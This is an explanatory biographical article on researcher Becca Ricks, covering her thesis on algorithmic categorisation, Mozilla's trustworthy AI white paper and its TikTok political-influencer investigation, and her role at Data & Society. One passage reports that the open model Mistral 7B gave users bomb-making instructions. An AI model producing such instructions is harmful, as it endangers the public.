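# Becca Ricks: career and research on recommender systems and AI accountability

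## Who is Becca Ricks, and what path did her career take?

Becca Ricks (Rebecca Ricks in some earlier sources) is a researcher, technologist and artist who studies how people interact with algorithms. She directs the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of scholars and government officials, at the research nonprofit Data & Society. She is known mainly for the work she published earlier at the Mozilla Foundation, where she rose to Head of Open Source Research and Investigations. There she wrote a 2020 white paper on trustworthy AI with Mark Surman, investigated political advertising on TikTok with Brandi Geurkink in 2021, and tested YouTube's user controls with Jesse McCrosky in 2022. A casebook on platforms and elections followed in 2024.

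Ricks held a Mozilla Foundation fellowship before she joined the foundation's staff. The foundation is a nonprofit that campaigns on privacy and on the conduct of large technology companies. Mozilla Foundation's *This is who we are* reports that its fellowships have supported more than 200 technologists. A separate arm, the Mozilla Corporation, is responsible for the Firefox browser, according to Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024).

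### Recommender systems and outside audits

Much of her work at Mozilla concerned recommender systems, software that chooses which items, such as videos, to show each user. These systems typically use a record of the user's past behavior to score each available item by how likely the user is to watch or click it, then show the items with the highest scores. The system then adds the user's reaction to the record and uses it for later recommendations.

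Geurkink said in Mozilla Foundation's *Meet Mozilla's Advocacy and Research Team* that YouTube's algorithm drove more than 700 million hours of viewing a day in 2021. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, writes in an abstract in ACM RecSys' *Keynotes* that personalization helps people find relevant material but risks polarizing them, and that those with money or connections to the platform get first access to users' attention.

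Algorithmic accountability is the aim that those who run automated systems can be made to explain them, have them checked and answer for their effects. One way to pursue it is an independent audit, in which people outside the company test a platform's system. Only the company has the system's code and logs, so auditors create test accounts or collect what real users receive, and reason back from the outputs. They can often establish what a system did to certain users in a certain period, but it is much harder to find out why, and the company may have changed the system by the time the results appear.

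Danaë Metaxa has a different criticism, summarized in Princeton CITP's announcement of Metaxa's talk, *The Future of Algorithm Auditing is Sociotechnical* (2023). Metaxa argues that audits focus on the technical parts of a system and neglect its users, who are also a changing part of it. Ricks had been interested in users since graduate school.

### NYU and the thesis on categorization

Ricks studied at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), a master's program where students make art and software together. NYU ITP's *Rebecca Ricks* places her in the class of 2017. Her student work was more literary than investigative. NYU Tisch's *Rebecca Ricks* mentions *Internal Security Zones*, a text generated from prison design handbooks, and *plastic in paradisum*, a 3D photographic study of objects people throw away.

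Her thesis was about algorithmic categorization, in which software sorts people into groups based on their online behavior. On her thesis blog in spring 2017, Ricks asked, "How does the way algorithms see us change the way we see ourselves?" Her draft literature review began with the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that power has no single center and passes through people in a network. She applied this idea to online advertising, drawing on a 2011 article by John Cheney-Lippold about how marketing had moved beyond fixed census categories. Marketers build profiles from people's searches and other online activity, and the categories shift as new data come in. In Ricks's example, from health advertising, a person the software categorized as Hispanic might not see the same advertisements and opportunities as someone categorized as white.

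The review then turned to what users understand about these systems, on which the studies disagreed. Eslami and colleagues found in 2015 that most of the Facebook users they studied did not know that an algorithm filtered their News Feed. Rader and Gray concluded the same year that most users knew they were not seeing every post. Ricks reported both results without trying to reconcile them. Rader and Gray also described a feedback loop in which users act on their beliefs about how the feed works, right or wrong, and their actions then influence the system. If so, a study of the software alone will miss part of what produces the recommendations.

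Ricks had planned surveys, a tool and probably a research paper. After feedback that this might be too much for a ten-week project, she turned to building things and trying them on people. As a design exercise, she asked six friends to draw their Facebook News Feed from memory. All six drew their friends' updates and the notification bar, four drew advertisements, and nobody drew the option to make a post public or private. The sample was tiny, and the counts mix two layouts because two friends drew the phone app and four drew the website.

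She based other experiments on her own data. She downloaded her Facebook archive and found that more than 200 advertisers had her contact information, including data collection companies and political candidates. She then wrote a browser extension that replaced the pictures in her feed with those advertisers' logos. Another program overlaid the faces in her tagged photographs to make a composite. She also built a Twitter search engine that filtered results by Aristotle's three kinds of persuasive appeal (logic, emotion and ethics) instead of Twitter's measure of relevance.

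By the later entries she was working toward a data portrait of what she called the "manufactured self." A visitor would log in with Facebook, and the application would use a commercial IBM service to predict the visitor's personality and buying habits. It would display these predictions with a 3D model of the visitor's face built from photographs. She showed the personality profile and the face as separate pieces at a student show, where people liked the face and wanted a clearer link between the two.

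Two conversations from those weeks anticipate her later methods. Taina Bucher, a scholar who collected people's stories about Facebook's algorithm, distinguished between asking whether users know an algorithm is at work and asking what they think it should do. Surya Mattu, who had built a tool that exposed parts of Facebook's advertising data, told Ricks to work with real data rather than hypotheticals. Mattu was then a fellow at Data & Society, and Ricks had also written to danah boyd, whom she listed as its head. Ricks joined the organization's staff years later.

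### The Human Rights Watch fellowship

From 2017 to 2018, Ricks was a Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellow at Human Rights Watch. The Ford Foundation and Mozilla had started the program to place technically skilled people in advocacy groups. Hosts for the second cohort included ColorOfChange and European Digital Rights (Mozilla, 2016).

Her subject there was corporate surveillance. The fullest account is Mozilla's interview *Rebecca Ricks* (2018), published on March 23, in the week after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data without their knowledge. Ricks was researching how companies govern the data they collect and documenting how private firms work with governments on surveillance technology. She pointed to Chinese companies whose facial recognition the state was also using. She said governments often collect biometric data first from minorities they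 have historically oppressed, who have the least protection.

She also recalled using Facebook's "like" button as a young user to express her personality. Facebook later used those likes in its advertising, and she found "something kind of perverse" in that. In the interview, she stated her concerns more than she reported findings. Mozilla linked to two of her other works, *How PayPal Shares Your Data* and *The Outrage Machine*, but gave no dates, so it is unclear whether she made them as a fellow.

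Ricks also worked in the technology industry as a design technologist, building prototypes with emerging technologies. Her Mozilla Foundation biography lists the job without an employer or dates, and it is unclear whether she held it before or after the fellowship.

### Researcher, then head of research, at Mozilla

The dates of Ricks's titles at the Mozilla Foundation are only approximate. On her website, she calls herself a researcher there who studies AI. If she was on staff when the white paper came out, she had joined by December 15, 2020. In 2021 she was Senior Researcher on the advocacy team. Her highest title, Head of Open Source Research and Investigations, appears on the Mozilla Foundation's page *Becca Ricks*, which also lists the Elections Casebook of February 27, 2024. She therefore held that title at some point after that date, but she may have received it well before.

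Describing her job in 2021, Ricks wrote that she had led technical explorations of TikTok's algorithm and policies, as well as collaborations with investigative journalists on how big technology companies enforce their rules. She wrote that she had "helped" with research into what YouTube users thought of the recommendation algorithm. The difference between leading and helping matters for credit because Geurkink, on the same page, described that year's large YouTube investigation as work she had been part of and was now extending.

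Ricks was also investigating Android apps by intercepting mobile traffic. To do this, a researcher routes a phone's connection through a computer that records which servers an app contacts and, where the encryption allows it, what the app sends. The researcher can then compare the record with the app's privacy policy. This gives firmer evidence than watching a recommendation feed, because the researcher can observe the data transfer itself rather than only the result of a hidden calculation.

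Ricks wrote that the research "powers the team's advocacy," and her colleagues on the page were mostly campaigners. One was pressing the workplace chat company Slack to let users block abusive messages, and another led a guide to privacy in consumer products. Like platforms, advocacy groups have reasons to publish results that serve their interests, which can mean results that embarrass a platform. That does not make Mozilla's findings wrong, but it makes it important that its methods are open.

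Engadget reported that in November 2024 the foundation cut 30 percent of its staff and ended its standalone advocacy division, though the foundation said advocacy remained central to its work. Ricks left sometime after February 2024. Her biographies give no date or reason for her departure, and no source connects it with the cuts.

### tendernet, committees and recognition

Ricks kept up the artistic side of her training alongside her research job. With Zoe Bachman, another ITP graduate, she founded tendernet, a feminist collective of artists, designers and programmers. Its best documented project is *Imagining Feminist Interfaces*, a series of workshops begun in 2019 on what voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri would be like if their designers started from feminist commitments. MOCA Toronto's *Imagining Feminist Interfaces* (2019) advertised a free workshop on the evening of November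 14, 2019, that required no coding skills. Others took place at a zine fair in Manhattan, a hackerspace in Brooklyn and a design conference in Providence.

Bachman and Ricks explained the thinking in *Every Voice Heard*, an NYU ITP essay written during the pandemic. They observed that voice assistants usually have a female voice by default. A 2017 survey by journalists had found that most assistants dodged or joked when users verbally abused them. Bachman and Ricks thought a less sexist script would not be enough. They wanted the people most affected by a technology to help decide what values go into it, and objected that even participatory design research tends to take people's ideas without letting them shape or refuse the product.

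The workshops opened with a discussion of what feminism meant to the participants. Beginners then talked about their own experience with voice technology or worked with transcripts of chatbot conversations, while a group with more coding experience programmed a first Alexa skill. Participants designed, among other things, an assistant that coaches users in salary negotiation and one that checks in on elderly people. Bachman and Ricks conceded that these designs were only speculative ideas. In the essay, they also drew on six principles from the design scholar Shaowen Bardzell. One of these, self-disclosure, requires an interface to show users the assumptions behind its design, which is close to what Ricks was asking of platforms in her day job.

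The collective lasted beyond the first round. AIGA Minnesota, a designers' association, advertised an online session with Bachman, Ricks and Katrina Peterson for Saturday, March 25. The notice has no year, but the session was probably in 2023, because the notice mentions the Toronto museum and 2023 was the first year after 2019 when March 25 fell on a Saturday.

Ricks has also served on two steering committees, according to Data & Society's *Becca Ricks*. One was for ABOUT ML, the Partnership on AI's project on documenting machine learning systems. The Partnership is a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. The other committee was for the Ford Foundation's public interest technology network. The foundation uses "public interest technology" to mean work in which technologists help organizations deal with problems such as algorithmic bias and online surveillance,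 much as Ricks had done at Human Rights Watch. The same biography says she was named one of the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics," but it gives no years for this or for her committee roles.

### Data & Society

Data & Society studies the social effects of data, automation and AI, and uses the results to argue for policy. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) described this work as an effort to close the gap in power between the technology industry and the public. Ricks's part of the organization, the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative (PTLC), works with people in government who buy, use or regulate technology.

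The PTLC has more than 500 members, including scholars, practitioners and local, state and federal officials. According to Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative*, officials seldom get to speak without representing their institution, so they keep to talking points and avoid risk. The PTLC therefore holds private events where they can admit what puzzles and constrains them. It also matches officials with experts, answers policy questions as they come up and provides longer analysis. Those it supports include representatives of state attorneys general, governors' offices, agencies and legislators.

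There is little evidence of how well this works. On Data & Society's page about the collaborative, Erie Meyer, former chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, praises the access to researchers, but she sits on its steering committee. Because the events are private, outsiders have little to judge, and Ricks's current work is harder to follow than her Mozilla reports, which anyone can read and dispute.

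Ricks has had two titles at Data & Society, first community manager and then project director. An older version of Data & Society's *Becca Ricks* lists her as community manager, as does its undated staff list, *People*, which also lists Charley Johnson as the PTLC's program director. Johnson, who created the collaborative, announced in Untangled's *Big Announcement* that September 30 had been his last day, most likely in 2025. A later staff list, *Our People*, no longer includes Johnson and lists Ricks as project director within the policy engagement team. The two staff lists indicate that she arrived before Johnson left, but the staff list in the 2025 annual report includes him and not her, without explanation. The exact dates of her arrival and promotion are not public. It is also uncertain how much of Johnson's role passed to her, since his announcement did not name a successor and her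 title differs from his.

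## What did she and Mark Surman mean by trustworthy AI?

*Creating Trustworthy AI*, the first of Ricks's main publications at Mozilla, is a plan for changing how companies build and run AI in consumer products. Ricks and Mark Surman wrote the paper, which appeared on December 15, 2020. Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) credits another 21 collaborators, including Geurkink. No source identifies which parts Ricks and Surman each wrote, so it is safest to read the paper as a statement of Mozilla's position that she helped write.

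Surman joined Mozilla in 2008 and spent more than a decade building up its philanthropic arm, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era*. In 2020 he was the foundation's executive director. He is now president of Mozilla and oversees its companies as well as its nonprofits. His position mattered because the paper was a guide to spending. Mozilla wrote in its launch post that it was focusing its "movement building" spending, more than $20 million a year, on trustworthy AI. It called the paper "more like an action plan" than traditional research, so it is fair to judge the paper by whether its proposed steps would work and whether they have.

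### A year of consultation and a public draft

Mozilla spent a year on the paper's theory of change, a map of the steps by which an organization expects its work to achieve its goal. Staff consulted scores of experts, reviewed the literature and drew on Mozilla's own campaigns about Facebook and YouTube. In May 2020 Surman released a draft and invited criticism. He explained in Mozilla's *Request for comment* that he had borrowed the phrase from the open process engineers use to set internet standards, such as those for email. Mozilla planned to take comments through September while it mapped existing projects in the field, and to publish a revised paper by the end of the year.

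The early commenters included the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, the European Commission and the Open Society Foundations. The Mozilla Foundation (2020) thanked 18 people by name that summer, all of them current or former Mozilla fellows. Its list of outside partners included none of the large platforms whose conduct the paper was meant to change. Mozilla had consulted people from industry earlier, but the published feedback came mostly from allies.

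### The definition and its limits

Mozilla took the term "trustworthy AI" from a European Union expert group. In the paper's introduction, the Mozilla Foundation defines it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. Surman distinguished the two main ideas, agency and accountability, by when they apply. Designers build agency into a product beforehand by giving people some control over it, while accountability comes after something has gone wrong, when people can demand better or governments can enforce rules. On a video platform, for example, working controls over recommendations would give users agency, and a regulator able to investigate harmful recommendations would provide accountability.

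"Demonstrably" is the most demanding word in the definition, because it requires a company to have evidence and not just a good reputation. But the definition sets no standard for that evidence, and a company could "consider" well-being and then do nothing about it. Mozilla's 2024 wording was firmer, requiring technology to "support" accountability and agency and "advance" well-being, though two people could still apply it to the same product and disagree.

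The paper also uses "AI" broadly, to cover everything from simple automation to complex machine learning, along with the people who maintain the systems, so a recommender system clearly qualifies. It then narrows its subject to consumer technology, meaning general-purpose internet products and services for a wide audience. This includes social media, search engines, smart home devices, and lending and hiring platforms. Mozilla mostly left out government surveillance, police facial recognition and military weapons because other groups already worked on those uses and because technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them.

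Commenters found the boundary hard to apply. Amazon's Ring doorbell is a consumer product, but Amazon shared Ring data with police departments. Google and Apple, both consumer technology companies, helped governments trace the contacts of people with COVID-19. Mozilla conceded that its definition might have to include consumer technology used by governments.

### Seven challenges

The Mozilla Foundation's executive summary of the paper groups the problems under seven headings, though the launch post lists eight and the foundation's library page lists climate separately. The first problem is monopoly, since only a handful of companies have the resources to build AI, which stifles competition. The second is data, which companies often collect and share invasively.

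Bias arises because models learn from data and rest on assumptions that reflect existing discrimination. Data scientists who read the draft added that the rules for building and testing a model can cause harm even when the data are sound. They gave the example of a team that counts a model as successful if it works for 99.99 percent of people, and so accepts in advance that it will fail the other 0.01 percent. Mozilla estimated that more than four billion people use consumer internet technology every day, and 0.01 percent of four billion is 400,000 people.

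Two of the headings concern how companies work. Many reveal little about their systems, so people can seldom hold anyone responsible when, for instance, software misidentifies a face. They also build products quickly, without questioning the values they put into them. Another heading covers what it takes to produce AI, both the energy it consumes and the poorly protected workers who maintain it out of sight.

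The last is safety and security. According to the summary, "bad actors" may carry out increasingly sophisticated attacks by exploiting AI systems. The summary does not mention the possibility that an AI system might pursue goals of its own or escape human control. Ricks appears to have made no public statement on extreme AI risk.

Mozilla later took a position on catastrophic risk in a status paper to which Ricks contributed without being one of its five authors. In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues (2024) placed Mozilla among the "AI realists," between unbridled optimism and existential fear. They complained that makers of closed models had focused lawmakers on hypothetical catastrophes at the expense of existing harms such as discrimination. They also held that openness would reduce "both everyday and catastrophic risks," but offered thin evidence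 that it would reduce catastrophic ones. Their main support was a public letter whose more than 1,800 signatories asserted that outside scrutiny makes technology safer. Scrutiny helps people find flaws, but it does not let a developer take back a model that anyone can already download and alter.

### Four changes that depend on one another

The theory of change has four parts, each with four signs Mozilla would use to recognize progress. The first part is a shift in industry norms. People who build AI would learn to think critically about their work, employers would want people with that training, and a wider range of people would take part in design. Mozilla was already supporting ethics teaching for computer science students at 17 American universities.

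The second part is new technology and business models for those builders to use. Mozilla planned to fund data trusts and data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and decide together who may use it. It also offered its own open source speech tools. One sign of progress is that artists and journalists help people imagine and criticize AI, which is close to what Ricks was doing with tendernet.

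Third, consumers would come to demand such products. Mozilla would inform them through its buying guide, *\*Privacy Not Included*, and organize them in campaigns like those it had run on Facebook, YouTube, Amazon, Venmo and Zoom. According to the summary, "Consumer demand alone will not shift market incentives" far enough, so the fourth part was regulation. Governments would acquire technical expertise, enforce existing laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, obtain the data they need to examine AI, and use their own purchasing to reward better products.

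The parts are easier to judge when several work together, and access to data is the best example. First, a platform opens its data and documentation to outside researchers and regulators. Mozilla had pressed Facebook and others to do this for political advertising, through interfaces that let outside software request the records. Researchers then compare what the system does with what the company has promised and what the law requires. If they find a discrepancy, campaigners can publicize it, users can complain, and a regulator with enough expertise can check the finding and open a case. The company then has to fix the product or answer for it, and continued access lets outsiders see whether the fix worked.

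This can fail if the company hands over incomplete data or the regulator lacks the staff to use them. A harder problem is that much of what Mozilla objected to, such as recommendations that people do not want, may be legal. In those cases, change has to come from public pressure instead of enforcement.

By 2024 Mozilla could point to one success at the start of this process. In September 2023 YouTube announced that it would give civil society researchers access to important data, and Surman and colleagues credited a Mozilla campaign that had lasted several years. The law probably mattered at least as much, because the EU's Digital Services Act had by then begun to require the largest platforms to open data to researchers, and Mozilla's own headline described voluntary access becoming mandatory. The status paper gives no case in which YouTube's data had led to a penalty or a changed product.

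### What the commenters objected to

About two months after releasing the draft, the Mozilla Foundation published five general criticisms from readers. Besides finding the boundary of consumer technology unclear, readers thought the draft gave racial justice too little prominence and relied too heavily on Western examples. Its discussion of privacy, for instance, centered on places that already had data protection laws and the means to enforce them. Some pointed to Indigenous scholars' proposals for governing data collectively.

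Machine learning specialists complained that the draft sometimes confused transparency with explainability. A company is transparent if it discloses how it designed a model or gives an accessible summary of what the model does. A model is explainable if someone can establish why it made a particular prediction from a particular input. A company could publish all its design choices and still be unable to tell a loan applicant why the model rejected her.

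The last and most fundamental objection was that the draft assumed AI should be built and considered only how to build it. Some deep learning models may be too complex ever to meet a high standard of explainability, and commenters thought certain systems should perhaps never be deployed. Mozilla agreed that the paper had to acknowledge this. But the four changes in the final summary all aim at better AI, and none of their 16 signs of progress is a decision not to build a system. Ricks showed more interest in refusal in the essay on voice assistants that she wrote with Bachman.

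In its launch post, Mozilla reported that it had sharpened its definitions, given racial justice more weight and brought in more diverse viewpoints. The post did not mention the confusion over transparency or the question of whether to build at all. The introduction to the final version still acknowledges that many of the examples come from the EU and the United States.

### Does consumer pressure move companies?

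Surman and colleagues were more confident about consumers in 2024 than the original summary was. They wrote that large technology companies have "no choice" but to change when enough users object to a practice. They reported that Mozilla's campaigns had mobilized more than 500,000 people since 2021. In one of their examples, Slack added a way to block other users in July 2023 after a Mozilla-led campaign. In another, a car industry association called for a federal privacy law two months later, following Mozilla's critical report on the data cars collect.

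The Slack case is the stronger of the two because campaigners asked for one specific feature and Slack added it. Carmakers can call for a law without changing what their cars record. In both cases Mozilla was judging its own campaigns, and it did not try to establish what the companies would have done without them. The status paper's most impressive example of public pressure came from outside Mozilla and had little to do with consumers. Hollywood writers and actors won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 by striking for months. Their unions could withhold labor the studios needed, whereas a dissatisfied user of a free service can usually only leave.

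Consumers can leave a product only if they have an alternative, and in the status paper Surman and colleagues saw no wave of mainstream products that gave people real choice. Surveys found that more than three-quarters of consumers worried about AI and misinformation and that fewer than 40 percent thought AI was safe and secure, yet millions used it at work. Surman and colleagues did not blame consumers for picking the convenient option. Their evidence supports the caution of 2020 better than it supports their own claim of "no choice."

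Their account of the other changes was also mixed. The teaching program had grown to 33 institutions and $2.7 million in awards, but leading AI companies had stopped publishing much of their research and some had cut spending on diversity. Mozilla had lobbied successfully for transparency requirements and binding rules on large models in the EU's AI Act. Ricks and Surman also welcomed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025.

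Mozilla's thinking had changed most on products. Surman and colleagues wrote that Mozilla had "come to believe" that open source and broad access to the market were key to agency and accountability. They compared the situation with the late 1990s, when Microsoft was close to monopolizing web browsers and Mozilla responded with an open source competitor. Their own figures show that the comparison is weak on cost. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of chips costing as much as $30,000 each. At that price, a thousand chips would cost $30 million, the total Mozilla had invested in Mozilla.ai, its open source AI company.

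They also conceded that openness alone does not make AI trustworthy. They cited Mistral 7B, an open model that the French company Mistral released in 2023. It gave users instructions for making bombs. Mistral's founder held that the people who build applications with a model are responsible for safety.

Mozilla has since gone further in the same direction. Its strategy for 2026 to 2028 aims to do "for AI what we did for the web" and has three pillars: open source AI, trusted AI products, and technology made "by and for everyone" (Mozilla, 2025). In August 2026, Surman introduced a framework for deciding what openness in AI requires in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. The following month, Mozilla announced a partnership with Mistral that made one of Mistral's models an option in Smart Window, an AI panel that Firefox users can turn on or off. In *Mozilla and Mistral*, Downes (2026)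 tried the panel and found that it could use his browsing history to tailor its answers. It wrongly answered his first question, which was who had written the page he was viewing.

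## What did her investigations of TikTok and election policies find?

The white paper had called for outsiders to check whether platforms keep their promises, and Ricks's next main publication attempted this on a small scale. Mozilla Foundation published *Th€se Are Not Po£itical Ad$*, which she wrote with Brandi Geurkink, in early June 2021. TikTok said it banned political advertising, but Ricks and Geurkink found that political groups could still support popular users, whose posts then looked like anyone else's. They had good evidence of this weakness in TikTok's system, but much less of how often groups paid for posts.

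Geurkink was Mozilla's Senior Manager of Advocacy. She had created its YouTube Regrets project, and she led campaigns to give outside researchers access to platform data, according to CPDP's *Brandi Geurkink*. She was a senior fellow at Mozilla from 2022 to 2024, then became the first executive director of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has more than 400 members and defends researchers' right to study how technology affects society. *These Are "Not" Political Ads*, Mozilla's web edition of the TikTok report, credits Ricks and Geurkink without separating their contributions. Ricks has said that she led Mozilla's technical explorations of TikTok, which suggests that she did most of the data work.

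### The gap in the ban

In 2021, advertisers could buy space from TikTok, which labeled and monitored the ads. They could also pay influencers directly, and the resulting videos looked like ordinary posts to TikTok. Influencers were supposed to add a hashtag such as #ad, but TikTok did not check. Dunkin' Donuts paid Charli D'Amelio, who had more than 100 million followers, up to $100,000 per post this way. Instagram and YouTube did more. Instagram gave creators a labeling tool and flagged unlabeled posts that looked sponsored, while YouTube had a checkbox that displayed a notice for the first 20 seconds of a video.

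BBC journalists had already found political groups using the gap. Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, the journalists identified dozens of anti-Trump videos whose creators had not disclosed payments from Bigtent Creative, an agency with some Democratic funding. TikTok removed the videos when the BBC asked about them, but they already had hundreds of thousands of views.

### How Ricks and Geurkink searched

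They did most of the research in February 2021. After reading TikTok's policies and public statements, they drew up a short list of popular U.S. political influencers. TikTok limited official access to its data, so they used an unofficial program by the developer David Teather to request lists of related accounts. They read posts from those accounts and added the hashtags and users that came up to their list. Then they checked each post's video, description and metadata for political content combined with signs of a paid partnership, such as language implying that the creator had received money or something else of value.

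Ricks and Geurkink called the result "a small dataset" and did not say how many accounts or posts it contained. In its announcement, the Mozilla Foundation mentioned "more than a dozen examples," which fits the 13 posts from 12 accounts listed in the report. Without a total, readers cannot calculate what share of the accounts had ties to political groups. Even with a total, the share would apply only to accounts the researchers chose or found through those they chose. The search also favored creators who talked about their sponsors, because those who kept quiet would have left little evidence.

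On February 24, in a separate test that did not require guessing who had been paid, the researchers checked whether TikTok's metadata marked different kinds of post as advertising. Posts in hashtag challenges that companies had bought through TikTok had the value "True" in a field called "IsAd." Influencers' posts had the value "False," even when the influencer had added #ad or #sponsored. The data TikTok sent out therefore did not identify openly declared advertisements as advertisements. TikTok could have kept other records internally, and the researchers wrote only that it did not "seem" to mark paid partnerships.

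### Who had paid whom?

Ricks and Geurkink used the US Federal Trade Commission's definition of payment, which covers any material compensation, including gifts and trips. A free flight to a conference therefore counts as payment, even if the creator owes nothing in return. Readers who take "paid" to mean "paid to post" will conclude more than the evidence supports.

Others had found the clearest cases of paid posts, which came from the political left. Besides the BBC's discovery, Reuters had reported that The 99 Problems, a progressive political action committee, paid eight users to make videos supporting Joe Biden without disclaimers, according to The Hill's *Researchers find loophole in TikTok's political advertising ban*. Ricks and Geurkink added a post from an account the committee created and funded, and another from a creator with about 100,000 followers.

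Most of the researchers' own examples came from the right, especially from people connected with Turning Point USA, a conservative nonprofit that recruits students. Its website listed 280 ambassadors and 11 contributors. The researchers cited a 2018 tax filing in which the group reported spending $5.8 million on a category that included its "influencer media programs." The filing gave no separate figure for influencers, so influencers may have received much less. The researchers also cited a *Washington Post* investigation that found the group paying young people to spread false messages on Twitter and Facebook, not TikTok.

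Ricks and Geurkink described the creators of three of the posts as paid contributors with formal ties to groups such as Turning Point USA, Prager University and Today is America. These creators had posted political messages without disclosing details of their pay. The ties are evidence of a financial relationship, but the researchers produced no contract or sum for any particular post.

The creators of the other eight "appear to have been flown out" to Turning Point USA events, including a student summit in Florida in December 2020. One told viewers that she was an influencer for the group and that "they're flying me out to West Palm Beach." Her video is a weak example of a hidden tie because she disclosed the trip in it, leaving unclear only whether she received anything more.

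Turning Point USA disputed the implication. Its spokesman, Andrew Kolvet, said in Digiday's *As gray area between ads and paid influence grows* that it had paid contracts with some social media figures but "We don't compensate the ambassador program." He also said it did not require people who received travel stipends to post. Kolvet had an interest in saying this, but nothing in the report contradicts him. Alyssa Locke, who had the largest following on Mozilla's list, appeared to be one of the unpaid ambassadors. Viewers might still want to know that a group had paid for a creator's trip.

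Mozilla claimed in its announcement that influencers "across the political spectrum have undisclosed paid relationships" with political organizations. If "paid" has its ordinary meaning of paid for posts, the evidence supports this claim for influencers on the left. For those on the right, it shows that a few had formal paid roles and a larger group had probably accepted travel.

*Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) says that the FTC's guidance on disclosing commercial partnerships does not apply to political ones. If this is right, a creator who took a campaign's money without disclosing it could break TikTok's rules without violating the FTC guidance that TikTok and Mozilla both cited.

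### Recommendations and TikTok's reply

"None of that was really being disclosed," Ricks told The Hill, adding that TikTok did not appear to be monitoring itself either. She and Geurkink wanted TikTok to let creators declare sponsorship when they upload a video, publish a searchable library of all advertising, including paid partnerships, and enforce its political ban against every form of paid influence. They were especially worried about a feature TikTok was testing that would let creators pay to promote their own videos.

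They asked lawmakers to adopt a technology-neutral definition of political advertising that included paid influencer posts. Platforms would have to label such posts for users and keep them in public archives. The archives would also have to show spending on political advertisements and how the advertiser chose its audience. Mozilla had already proposed much of this to the European Union, which was then drafting its rules.

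TikTok did not contest the findings in its statement to Digiday. It said it did not allow political advertising, was investing in enforcement and appreciated feedback from Mozilla's researchers, who had been talking to it since January. About a week before the report came out, TikTok had introduced a policy on branded content, meaning posts that a creator makes for a sponsor, and a "branded content toggle" that creators could use to declare such posts. In a note added to the recommendations, the Mozilla Foundation (2021) said it was "cautiously optimistic" about the toggle and had raised the problem with TikTok during the research. Despite the timing, Mozilla's warning probably did not prompt the change, because a company is unlikely to write a policy and build a setting in the week or so between the warning and the launch.

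The voluntary disclosure toggle also works better for commercial sponsorships than for political ones. A creator paid by a shoe company can switch it on and keep the post up. But because TikTok bans paid political content, a creator paid by a campaign would be admitting a violation by switching it on, and so has a reason not to disclose the payment.

### TikTok's rules since then

Ricks and Geurkink were inconsistent about whether the ban already covered influencers. They described TikTok's policies as prohibiting paid political posts, but also urged the company to make sure the ban included such posts. In August, TikTok (2022) stated that the ban included "content influencers are paid to create" and conceded that explaining this to creators had been a challenge in 2020. Tubefilter (2022) reported the admission alongside Mozilla's findings, but this does not show that Mozilla's report prompted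 it.

TikTok's written rules are now close to what Mozilla asked for. Its *Politics, Governments, and Elections* policy, last updated in October 2025, prohibits paid political advertising in creators' branded content, in undisclosed advertisements and in Promote, a tool for paying to boost a post. Candidates, parties and political action committees may not advertise at all. Mozilla also wanted a public library of every advertisement, but TikTok's November 2023 branded content policy provides for adding posts to a Commercial Content Library "where required by law."

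Enforcement is easier when advertisers have to go through TikTok. In October 2024 a watchdog submitted test advertisements containing election misinformation, and TikTok approved four. A spokesman told Ortutay (2024), in *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation*, that the approvals were errors at the first stage of moderation and that the four advertisements never ran. In October 2026 TikTok reportedly refused advertisements for a documentary about Elon Musk because it considered them political (Chen, 2026, *TikTok reportedly bans ads for Musk documentary before its wider US release*).

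Influencers remain harder to police. Linzer and colleagues report that campaigns hired creators to post on TikTok before the 2026 midterm elections despite the rule. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, posed as a political consultancy and offered 60 American influencers $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute video supporting a congressional candidate, on condition that they hide the payment. Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026) reports that 21 expressed interest without objecting to the condition and five refused.

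Those 21 are the 35 percent who "agree" in the headline of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026). Only nine influencers or their representatives, 15 percent of those contacted, confirmed by phone that they would conceal the payment, and one talent manager later denied accepting anything. NewsGuard ended the test before anyone made a video, so it did not measure whether TikTok would have caught one. Still, NewsGuard reported its sample size and gave everyone the same explicit condition, so its test is better evidence of creators' willingness to hide payments than Mozilla's search.

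### The Android investigation and a plan for TikTok data

Ricks's 2021 investigation of the data that Android apps share does not seem to have led to a published report. The Mozilla Foundation's page on her gives a total of four projects. Three are the white paper, the YouTube study and the Elections Casebook, and the fourth is presumably the TikTok report.

By July 2023 Ricks headed Mozilla's Open Source Research and Investigations team. According to Fortune (2023), the team was developing tools for TikTok users to report what the app recommended to them. These tools could have addressed a weakness of the 2021 search by collecting the recommendations people actually received, but there is no sign of published results from them.

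### The Elections Casebook

The team's next election project moved beyond the United States and mostly away from TikTok. *Mozilla's Elections Casebook* (Ricks and Madung, 2024) introduced three case studies by researchers who study platforms in Brazil, India and Liberia. The local findings are those researchers' own. Ricks and Odanga Madung wrote the overview with their team and concluded that platforms are "consistently unprepared" for elections outside North America and Europe and spend too little on them.

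Divij Joshi's study of India's 2019 general election describes how parties use WhatsApp to target voters. A party buys personal data such as names, phone numbers, religion and caste from brokers and divides voters into segments. It then creates a WhatsApp group for each segment and sends it tailored messages. WhatsApp began as a private messaging app, but a group can now hold 1,024 people and some of its broadcast features reach 5,000.

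Lorena Regattieri and Débora Salles found a similar use of WhatsApp and Telegram after Brazil's 2022 election, when members of public groups built and spread conspiracy theories about the result. Ricks and Madung wrote that researchers had "zero visibility" into this. They did not reconcile that claim with the detailed account of the groups' activity, and their overview gives no count of messages or groups.

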